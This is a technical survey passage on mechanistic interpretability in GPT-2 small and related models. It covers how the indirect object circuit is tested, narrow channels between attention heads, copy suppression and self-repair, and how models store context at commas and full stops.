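*Interpretability in the Wild* sets three tests for a circuit. One of these, *faithfulness*, requires the circuit's average logit difference $F(C)$, measured with all other heads mean-ablated, to be close to the full model's, $F(M)$. $F(C)$ was about 3.10 and $F(M)$ was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's average logit difference.

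This test allows a circuit to omit heads that the model really uses. If a model has two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

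should be small. In the example, removing the known copy would leave the circuit with nothing, while the model would carry on with its other copy.

There are far too many sets to test them all. The circuit did well on random sets and on whole classes of heads, but it failed when the team added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The sets with the largest gaps combined heads such as L2H2, L4H11, L5H5 and L10H7 from several classes. The team couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

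*Minimality* requires each head $v$ to make a difference in at least one situation. There must be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and restoring L8H10 raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, but the bar was low. Restoring the backup head L9H0 in its most favourable test changed the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45, about 1 per cent of the model's total. L9H6 passed for an odd reason. When the other two name movers were already gone, removing it *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the test counts changes in either direction.

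The team also tested a circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers and with fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the full circuit. It did worse on completeness when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but the worst gaps for the two circuits were similar.

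All these tests leave the MLPs intact. Ablating the first MLP reverses the model's preference between the names. Ablating all the later MLPs together also reverses it, giving a logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads account for how information moves between positions, but the circuit doesn't describe how the MLPs transform that information along the way.

### How the score depends on the test

The figure of 87 per cent also reflects choices about how to run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed these choices while keeping the circuit the same:

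| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ignore the positions at which each head is supposed to act | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Score each prompt separately and then average the scores | Higher |

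The last change can greatly alter the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, a score of 89 per cent. Scoring each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average to 138 per cent.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit's average looks good partly because prompts where it does better than the model offset prompts where it does worse. Miller and colleagues consider ablating connections at specific positions the closest match to the circuit as proposed, and this method gives a median well above 100 per cent. A score that high means the excluded connections, taken together, normally work against the right answer, so the circuit is an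 incomplete explanation without them.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three stricter statistical tests, and the circuit failed them all. It didn't perform equivalently to the full model, removing it didn't eliminate all the information relevant to the task, and some of its connections were unnecessary. About 20 per cent of its connections could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. But the circuit was significantly more faithful than random subnetworks, even ones with 90 per cent as many connections as the full model. The circuit clearly reflects something real in the model, although its boundary is imprecise.

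The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it has to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an ordinarily trained model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85 per cent faithfulness on this task, 4,000 to reach 90 per cent and 16,000 to reach 95 per cent. Much of the remaining behaviour seems to depend on very many small contributions.

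### Narrow channels between heads

Path patching shows that one head affects another, but not what passes between them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these signals in the weights. They split the matrix $W = W_O W_V$, which determines what a head copies, into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part reads the hidden state along one direction, $v_i$, and writes to it along another, $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. They then measured how strongly each part connects to a later head, using the formula that Wang later applied to whole heads.

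The results for whole heads were too noisy to reveal the known connections, but the results for their separate parts were much clearer. One of the 64 parts of L8H6 connects to the name mover L9H9 with a strength five standard deviations above the average of the others. The other S-inhibition heads show a similar pattern, and the duplicate-token head L3H0 connects to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts. These heads therefore pass information through one or two of the 768 dimensions of the hidden state.

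Merullo and colleagues found no such narrow channel from previous-token heads to induction heads, even though Wang's map shows a strong connection from L4H11 to all five main induction heads. This may be because identifying which of 50,257 tokens came before probably takes many dimensions, while one is enough to indicate "the first name" or "the second name".

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the channels matter by deleting one part at a time from the model's weights. They measured L9H9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the strongest part of an S-inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though the deletion had little effect for L7H3.

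They then replaced an S-inhibition head's entire output with a vector along its channel. Scaling the vector in one direction moved L9H9's attention away from the first name in the prompt, and scaling it in the opposite direction moved attention away from the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The vector came from the weights and contained no information about the names in the prompt. This result is strong evidence for the position signal that the Redwood team had inferred from altered prompts.

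One objection to this kind of experiment comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which shows that patching along a direction can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first number is 1 in the first prompt and −1 in the second, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second number, but it is 0 in both prompts, so neither number can explain why the model answers the prompts differently. Patching the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the second prompt into the first changes the hidden state from $(1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$. The second number is now −1, a value it had in neither prompt, so the output may change even though the model never used this direction to distinguish the prompts.

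Merullo and colleagues respond that their channels have a large effect on the final answer. Patching them between closely matched prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference on average and made the model switch to the other name in 35 per cent of cases. But the illusion can also produce large effects, so this doesn't rule it out. The weight edits are a better answer, because deleting part of a head removes only what that head normally contributes, and deleting a part the model doesn't use should change nothing.

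Later work suggests that a single direction carries only some of the information. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), changing one direction only partly reversed GPT-2 small's answers, while changing a slightly larger set of directions reversed them almost completely. Deleting such a set at the second occurrence of the repeated name lowered GPT-2 small's score to 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while deleting a set at the last position left it at 0.83. This supports the proposed circuit, in which the crucial information passes through the second "John". Five other models, including GPT-2 medium and large, kept more of their performance unless the deletion covered both positions.

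The channels also affect a task with more than two candidates. Merullo and colleagues listed several objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had GPT-2 small name the missing one. They then set the strongest channels of the S-inhibition heads to values that direct L9H9 to a chosen place in the list. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent. With eight, it reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The same channels can therefore select among several items, although the values for different places begin to overlap at around nine or ten objects. The researchers chose the values using the position of the right answer, so setting them isn't a way to make the model better at the task.

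### Prompts that should defeat the circuit

If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. *Interpretability in the Wild* tested this by adding a sentence about "Mary" to the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence was about "John" instead, this happened only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the errors came from repeating "Mary" and not from the longer text.

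The model still got most of these prompts right, which the simple algorithm can't explain. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well as the model on prompts with "Mary was happy" added between the two clauses, so that both names appear twice. They also tried prompts with "Mary" three times:

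| Times the right name appears | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit should have failed on the last two rows, but it did better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which ablates every path outside the circuit. In the original prompts, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes paths to the duplicate-token heads only from that position. In the new prompts, "Mary" also repeats, but the test ablates the paths that would carry that information. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive information only about the repetition of the wrong name, which lets the circuit choose the right one.

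Nainani and colleagues repeated the original path patching on the new prompts to find out how the full model handles them. The same 26 heads were important, in the same roles. The main difference was that information from the second "Mary" now moves along the same kinds of path as information from the second "John". Adding ten connections for these paths brought the circuit's logit difference to 1.62, compared with the model's 2.12. For prompts with "Mary" three times, adding 20 connections brought it to 0.97, compared with the model's 1.23.

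In the full model, the circuit detects both repetitions, and they compete. L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", which helps explain why the model is less confident. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John", which helps explain why the model is still usually right. In these prompts the second "John" is also the most recent name, so a preference for recent repetitions would be enough to produce this result. Swapping the last two names in the prompts would test that.

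Nainani and colleagues suggest another factor. L2H2, one of the previous-token heads, attends more to whichever name came first in the prompt, and the model does better when that is the right name. But it isn't clear how the extra attention would improve the model's answers. In the circuit, information from L2H2 helps the model avoid a name, so extra attention to the right name should make the answer worse. The evidence for L2H2's role is mostly its attention pattern, and the researchers leave the details to later work.

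### The same roles in other heads

The division of labour has held up better than the exact list of heads. Researchers can check the role of each class, except the backup heads, in at least two ways. The S-inhibition heads have the most support, with evidence from path patching, the weights and altered prompts. However, *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a fast automated method, which estimates the importance of each connection, missed some of these heads when it had to return a small circuit. A slower method that started from a larger selection recovered all four. Wang's map of GPT-2 small puts two of the three name movers in the same community as the five main induction heads, so the two kinds of copying seem to share some machinery.

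The number of heads involved can change when the same model is trained again. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ran GPT-2 small on one prompt and replaced some heads' outputs at the last position with outputs from a second prompt that had a different right answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the second answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random training seed, needed two each. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate on the original task.

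The set of three heads is consistent with a circuit of 26 because the outputs copied from the second prompt already reflect the work of earlier heads in that run. The test therefore finds the heads that can deliver the answer, but not all the heads that help compute it. The count also depends on the 90 per cent threshold, since a pair of heads that succeeded 89 per cent of the time would not qualify.

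The differences between training runs are too large for the threshold to explain them all. He and colleagues compared ten runs of Pythia-160m, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. All ten were 91 to 99 per cent accurate, but the best single head could switch the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and only 23.6 per cent in another. Even within one run, the best head's success rate fell from 93 to 29 per cent late in training, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent. The list of 26 heads therefore describes one finished model, and another model trained in the same way could choose the right name just as reliably with different heads.

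## Suppressing a copied word: head L10H7 and self-repair

Two heads in the indirect object circuit, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the correct name and lower its logit, making the model's answer worse. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain this by studying L10H7 on ordinary web text, where the word it suppresses is often wrong. They argue that its main role is to correct the model when earlier layers predict a repeated word too strongly. This suppression also partly explains why removing the name movers did so little damage.

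### How L10H7 lowers a word

After "All's fair in love and", the next word should be "war", but components in GPT-2 small's earlier layers predict "love", copied from earlier in the sentence. At "and", L10H7 computes its query from a hidden state that already encodes this prediction, so it attends to the position where "love" appeared. It then lowers the logit of "love". This raises the probability of "war" without the head needing any information about "war", because the probabilities must sum to 1.

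In an invented example, the earlier components give "love" a logit of 4 and "war" a logit of 3, and the other tokens have a combined probability of 25 per cent. "Love" then has a probability of 55 per cent and "war" 20 per cent. If L10H7 lowers the logit of "love" by 2, these probabilities become 14 and 38 per cent. If the next word is "war", the loss falls from 1.60 to 0.96 nats, but if the text repeats "love", the loss rises from 0.60 to 1.96 nats. Over many such cases, the suppression lowers the average loss if the repeated word is correct less than about 32 per cent of the time.

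L10H7 therefore helps if the model is overconfident about repetition. In a well-calibrated model, tokens given a probability of 55 per cent are right 55 per cent of the time. McDougall and colleagues estimated how each head's direct contribution to the logits changes GPT-2 small's overconfidence. Most heads increase it, while L10H7 stands out for reducing it. They also write that removing L10H7 would make the model underconfident, but this contradicts their result and is probably a slip. They caution that better calibration may be a side effect and not the reason the head forms in training.

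On average, L10H7 improves the model's predictions only slightly. Ablating its direct contribution raises the loss on web text by about 0.010 nats, and ablating its effects through later components raises it by 0.0016. Half of the head's benefit comes from 5 per cent of tokens. McDougall and colleagues checked a sample of these tokens and found that 80 per cent fitted the proposed mechanism: the model was already predicting a word from the context, L10H7 attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

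### What the weights show

The same steps are visible in the weights. Suppose L10H7 attends to a single position that contains information about only one token, $t$. McDougall and colleagues represent the token by $m_t$, the output of the first MLP when its input is the vector for $t$, because later parts of GPT-2 small rely on this more than on the original token vector. The head then changes the logits by

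$$W_U W_O W_V\, m_t,$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts hidden states into logits. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, $t$ is among the ten tokens whose logits fall most. Many of the exceptions are words such as "of" and "the", which a model has little reason to copy. In real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78 per cent of cases. The most suppressed token is often another form of the attended word. For example, attending to "prisons" can lower "prison" the most.

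To test the attention step, McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query made from the direction in $W_U$ that raises one token's logit, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key was that of the same token. GPT-2 uses one matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, so a head that attends to copies of the current token might also pass this test. But when they made the query from $m_t$ instead, the matching token typically ranked only between 60th and 80th. L10H7 therefore attends to copies of the token that the model is predicting, rather than copies of the current token.

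### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues then tried to remove everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. From each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.

To see how much this changed the model's predictions, they used the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

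$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t) \ln \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}.$$

It is zero when the original predictions $\pi$ and the altered ones $\pi'$ are identical. The share of the head's effect that the ablation retains is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}},$$

where each bar denotes an average over web text, and "head removed" means mean-ablating the head's direct contribution to the logits. If removing the head produced a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression produced 0.023, the share would be 77 per cent.

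| What remains of L10H7 | Share of effect retained |
|---|---|
| Output only from strongly predicted tokens | 95.2% |
| Only the part that lowers each attended token's own logit | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |
| Full output, but attention computed only from how strongly the model predicts each token | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a learned adjustment for each token | 61% |

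The 76.9 per cent in the third row is the paper's main result. The ablation in that row uses the attention weights from the intact model, so it tests which tokens matter but not how the head computes those weights. The ablations in the last two rows test that computation and explain much less. Part of L10H7's query is perpendicular to the direction for the predicted word, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what that part represents. They also don't explain when the head suppresses a word strongly or weakly.

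The share also depends on the measure. Copy suppression retains 82 per cent of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45 per cent when increases and decreases can't cancel out. Cancellation matters because L10H7 makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improves. Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50 per cent on the KL measure, so a fairly high score isn't unique to heads that suppress copies. But L10H7 scores highest, and the evidence from the weights is more specific.

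Olsson and colleagues had earlier found heads that do the opposite of induction, making the token that would continue a repeated pattern less likely. Copy suppression also explains these heads. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that make the correct name less likely in the indirect object task also tend to act this way on random repeated sequences. In both tasks, they suppress a token that other heads copy. McDougall and colleagues found such heads in several families of models, though those in Llama 2 were weaker.

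### Direct and total effects

When researchers remove a head that copies a word, L10H7 has less to suppress, so the word's logit falls by less than the removed head contributed. This is one form of self-repair, in which later components make up for part of an ablation's effect.

A component's *direct effect* is what its output adds to a logit when everything else stays the same. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let all later components respond. Suppose a copying head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and L10H7 responds by subtracting 1.4. Together they add 0.6. If researchers ablate the copying head, its 2 disappears, but so does L10H7's −1.4, and the logit falls by only 0.6. The copying head has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair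 as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

which here is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4.

The logit would also fall by 0.6 if L10H7 were absent and a later head added nothing in the intact model but added 1.4 once the copying head was removed. Researchers can't tell from the ablation alone whether a later head stopped opposing the answer or started supporting it, so they also have to compare each later component's contribution before and after.

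The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A previous-token head acts at an earlier position and can't add directly to the final logits, but ablating it may still damage a prediction through the heads that use its output.

### Self-repair in the indirect object task

McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured every later component's contribution to the logit difference. If component $c$ contributes $x_c$ before the ablation and $y_c$ after it, its share of the self-repair is

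$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39 per cent. To check that these two heads were responding to the name movers, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to them with activations from prompts containing three different names. Both heads then attended about equally to the two names.

Much of the rest comes from the backup name movers. The model's weights suggest that when a name mover copies a name, L10H7 and L11H10 attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes L10H7 and L11H10 suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. It isn't clear what signal the backup heads respond to, since deleting the direction for the predicted name from the name movers' output hardly changed what most of the backup heads did.

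In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the extra contribution does support the answer.

The response is also specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues ranked the other heads by how much more they mattered after the name movers were removed. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. This suggests that general disruption is not enough to produce the response.

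L10H7 is itself subject to self-repair. When it lowers a word's logit, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so L11H10 suppresses the word more if L10H7 is missing.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair in ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and resample-ablated one attention layer at a time. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the model's top answer, while most of the others hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

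Late MLPs also compensated. In the intact model they often lowered the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that answer was ablated. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text, in models including GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each head, they looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Later components sometimes did almost nothing and sometimes overcompensated, so that the prediction improved after the ablation. So no fixed correction can convert a measured total effect into a direct one.

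Part of the compensation comes from layer normalisation, which involves no later head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything else in the hidden state counts for more. For a head whose output reaches only the final hidden state,

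$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, measured relative to the average logit, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. It would have fallen by 0.5 if the scale had not changed, so the 2 per cent change in scale makes up for 0.19 of the loss.

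Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough guide because the estimate covers only the tokens where the head matters most and limits each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent. They also describe the 30 per cent as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. The choice of ablation also matters, because zero ablation can change the length of the hidden state more than mean or resample ablation.

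Some of the remaining compensation comes from small numbers of neurons in the last MLP. In Pythia-160m, the neuron that compensated most for a missing head usually lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, as L10H7 does. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and none was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

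### A learned function or a by-product?

Training could favour self-repair for its own sake. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that dropout teaches a model to cope with missing parts. The Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that there is also a "natural dropout", in which training updates occasionally break a component and models that can cope with the loss do better. The specific response that Gong and colleagues found is compatible with this conjecture, but doesn't show that training favoured backup heads because they protect against failure.

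Self-repair may instead be a by-product of things the model does anyway. Normalisation is the clearest case, though Gong and colleagues show that it isn't the main cause of self-repair in the indirect object task, since the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their response when normalisation was held fixed. Self-repair through copy suppression is a by-product in a similar sense, because copy suppression lowers the loss in the intact model and compensates for an ablation only because its input has changed.

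Backup heads could be a by-product as well. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer improves on a running guess at the next token. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the output of the first to act indicates to later heads that the task is done. Consistent with this, the backup heads start copying names when they receive the hidden state that the name movers normally read. Head L21H1 in GPT-2 medium also contributes less when researchers add its own output to its input. But Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that self-repair doesn't occur for previous-token and induction heads, so the idea may apply only to some tasks.

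Ahmad and colleagues give more direct evidence that the compensation is already present before any ablation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carry much of the answer and varied the strength of their signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). A later component's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line,

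$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes less to the answer as the signal gets stronger. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the response at strengths in between. If a component switched on only after damage, its response would have stayed flat and then risen.

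A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. If $\lambda = 0$ means the name movers are removed, a line through Gong and colleagues' two averages for the backup heads would have $a = 1.68$ and $\gamma = -1.11$, which gives 0.57 at normal strength. This is only an illustration, since the two studies measure contributions differently. When Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, the backup heads responded more strongly, which fits a gradual response better than a sudden switch.

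Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to normalisation in the cases they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the hidden state the way removing a head does.

In some larger models, layers also oppose each other more generally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer in five of seven model families partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. This happens in ordinary runs, develops during training, and gets stronger when they amplify the previous layer's output. They suggest, but haven't tested, that one layer adds several possibilities and the next removes the unsuitable ones. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain self-repair there.

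Most of this evidence supports the view that self-repair is a by-product. Training produces the components that compensate, but L10H7 is useful in the intact model, and normalisation compensates through simple arithmetic. The backup heads are the least certain case because researchers still don't know which signal they respond to or how much they help on ordinary text.

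## Context stored at commas, full stops and the ends of names

In the indirect object task, GPT-2 small attends to the names themselves. With longer phrases, a model could instead store the meaning of the whole phrase at one position and read it from there later. Because of the causal mask, that position must be the phrase's last token or a later one. In "John hates parties, and avoids them", the meaning of "John hates parties" could be stored at "parties", the comma or any later token. Likewise, only the last token of a name and later positions can reflect the full name.

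### Sentiment at a comma

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models track whether a text is positive or negative. They prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which should continue with a word like "great". They found a circuit of nine attention heads by path patching between positive and negative versions of the prompts.

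Three of the four most important heads, L9H2, L10H1 and L10H4, attend from the last position to the adjective and the verb. The fourth, L8H5, attends mainly to the second "movie", a word that is neither positive nor negative. L8H5 can still read the sentiment there because L7H1 and L7H5 have already copied it from the adjective and verb. Patching the paths from these two heads through L8H5 and L9H2 changed the logit difference by 7 and 4 per cent. GPT-2 small therefore stores some sentiment at an intermediate word, but reads most of it directly from the adjective and verb.

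Tigges and colleagues studied punctuation in a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, because it was the smallest they tried that could do a harder task. The task uses a short story in which Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends with "Jack feels very", and the model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous". At the last position, the important heads attend mostly to "feels" or the second "Jack". At those two positions, heads attend most to the comma after "Jack loves parties". The information seems to travel from the phrase to the comma, then to "Jack" or "feels", and from there to the prediction.

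To measure how much the comma contributes, researchers replaced value vectors in the attention heads with those from a story in which the two characters' preferences were reversed. They also froze the attention patterns, because otherwise the model might have attended less to the changed comma and relied on the words of the phrase instead. The comma would then have looked unimportant even if the model normally depends on it.

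| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The phrases and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

A single comma therefore contributed about as much as all the words of the phrase before it.

The comma matters in real text too. Tigges and colleagues had Pythia 2.8B classify one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model already classified correctly. They had previously found a direction in the hidden states that separates positive words from negative ones. Deleting this direction at every position lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Deleting it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, a drop nearly half as large.

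Commas account for a smaller share of the effect on the logit difference, about a quarter. Deleting the sentiment direction everywhere reduced the logit difference by 71 per cent, while deleting it only at commas reduced it by 18 per cent. Replacing the whole hidden state at each comma with an average did about as much damage as deleting the sentiment direction there, which suggests that sentiment was most of the information the model used from the commas for this task.

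### Distance from the phrase

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the model relies more on punctuation when the phrase is further away. They ended each statement of preference with a full stop and added irrelevant text after it, about the character's hat, for example. They then compared the effect of replacing the values at the full stops with the effect of replacing those in the phrases:

| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops divided by effect of phrases |
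|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no extra text, the full stops had less than a third of the phrases' effect. With 22 extra tokens, their effect was 15 per cent larger than the phrases'. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the full stops' effect grew or the phrases' effect shrank. Twenty-two tokens is only about one sentence, so the results don't show what happens over hundreds of tokens.

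Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues also found evidence, in *LLM-Microscope*, that models depend on minor tokens. Deleting commas and common words such as articles from the input lowered scores on a test of general knowledge and on one that requires reading long texts, even when the deleted tokens were irrelevant to the question. But removing such words from distant context did no harm when O'Connor and Andreas retrained their models on the altered text. The patching results are better evidence of storage because patching leaves the text grammatical.

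### Full stops and question marks in GPT-2 small

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested punctuation in GPT-2 small using RuleTaker, a set of logic problems. Each problem consists of facts and rules followed by a question, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The answer is true, false or unknown. According to a later version of the paper, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), GPT-2 small answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly before fine-tuning (further training on these problems), which is no better than guessing, and 96 per cent afterwards. The results therefore describe a fine-tuned model, and ordinary GPT-2 small may use punctuation differently.

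Chauhan and colleagues zeroed some of the hidden states leaving one layer at a time. To test necessity, they zeroed only those at the full stops and the question mark, and to test sufficiency, they zeroed all the others. In GPT-2 small, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers (7 to 11). The same was true of one of the 24 layers in DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and none in Gemma (2 billion).

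These late-layer results are probably weak evidence about storage. The prompts end with the question, so the model presumably gives its answer at the question mark. If so, the question mark must be necessary and sufficient after layer 11, as the last token of any prompt would be, because no attention remains to bring in information from other positions. The results for layers 7 to 10 are more informative, but they show only that the information needed for the answer has reached the answer position by then. The question mark alone was also necessary and sufficient in layers 7 to 11, so the full stops added nothing essential there.

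Zeroing the full stops in any of layers 0 to 4 greatly reduced accuracy, although the full stops weren't sufficient on their own in those layers. This fits the idea that full stops hold information the model has yet to move to the question mark.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The question mark alone was also sufficient after layer 4, but not after layer 5 or 6, even though a later hidden state should contain at least as much of the answer. And if the question mark is sufficient after layer 4, the full stops shouldn't be necessary there. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they zeroed the full stops, kept the question mark and restored a growing share of the remaining tokens. Accuracy fell as they restored more of the model's hidden states, probably because the model was responding to the unnatural mixture of real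 states and zeros.

Accuracy was also high when only the full stops kept their hidden states after layer 7. Chauhan and colleagues think that information moves from the full stops to the question mark at about this depth. But the question comes after the facts and rules, so the causal mask prevents the full stops' hidden states from containing anything about it. Setting the other positions to zero therefore removes all information about the question. The correct answers must come from something else, such as a tendency for certain facts to appear with certain answers.

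The comparison with the larger models has a similar problem. After the last layer, only the position that gives the answer can matter, so punctuation should be both necessary and sufficient if that position is a punctuation mark, and neither otherwise. But in DeepSeek-Coder, punctuation was sufficient at that point and not necessary. The difference between the models may therefore come partly from how the test worked in each one.

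Chauhan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small relies more on punctuation because its shorter context may lead it to compress information early, but Tigges and colleagues expected storage at punctuation to become more important as contexts grow. The three models also differ in size, architecture and training, so comparing them can't show which view is correct.

### Swapping the first full stop

Swapping hidden states between two texts is a better test of storage because the swapped states come from real text and the first full stop is far from where the model answers. Suppose one text begins "Dave is nice." and another begins "Ben is purple." Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the full stop in the first text with the one from the second, then asked "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers as though it had read the second text, the swapped state must have contained information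 about Ben.

In GPT-2 small, the answers matched the second text most often when the swap at the full stop came after layer 4. In DeepSeek-Coder, the match rate was just above 20 per cent in most layers but jumped to about 60 per cent at layer 4. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. Swapping the words of the first sentence instead gave a high match rate in the early layers, followed by a sharp drop. In GPT-2 small, this drop ended at about the layer where the effect of the full stop peaked. The model therefore seems to move the content of the sentence to its full stop during the first few layers and to use it from there soon afterwards. An earlier paper by Chauhan and Geiger, *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, reached a similar conclusion.

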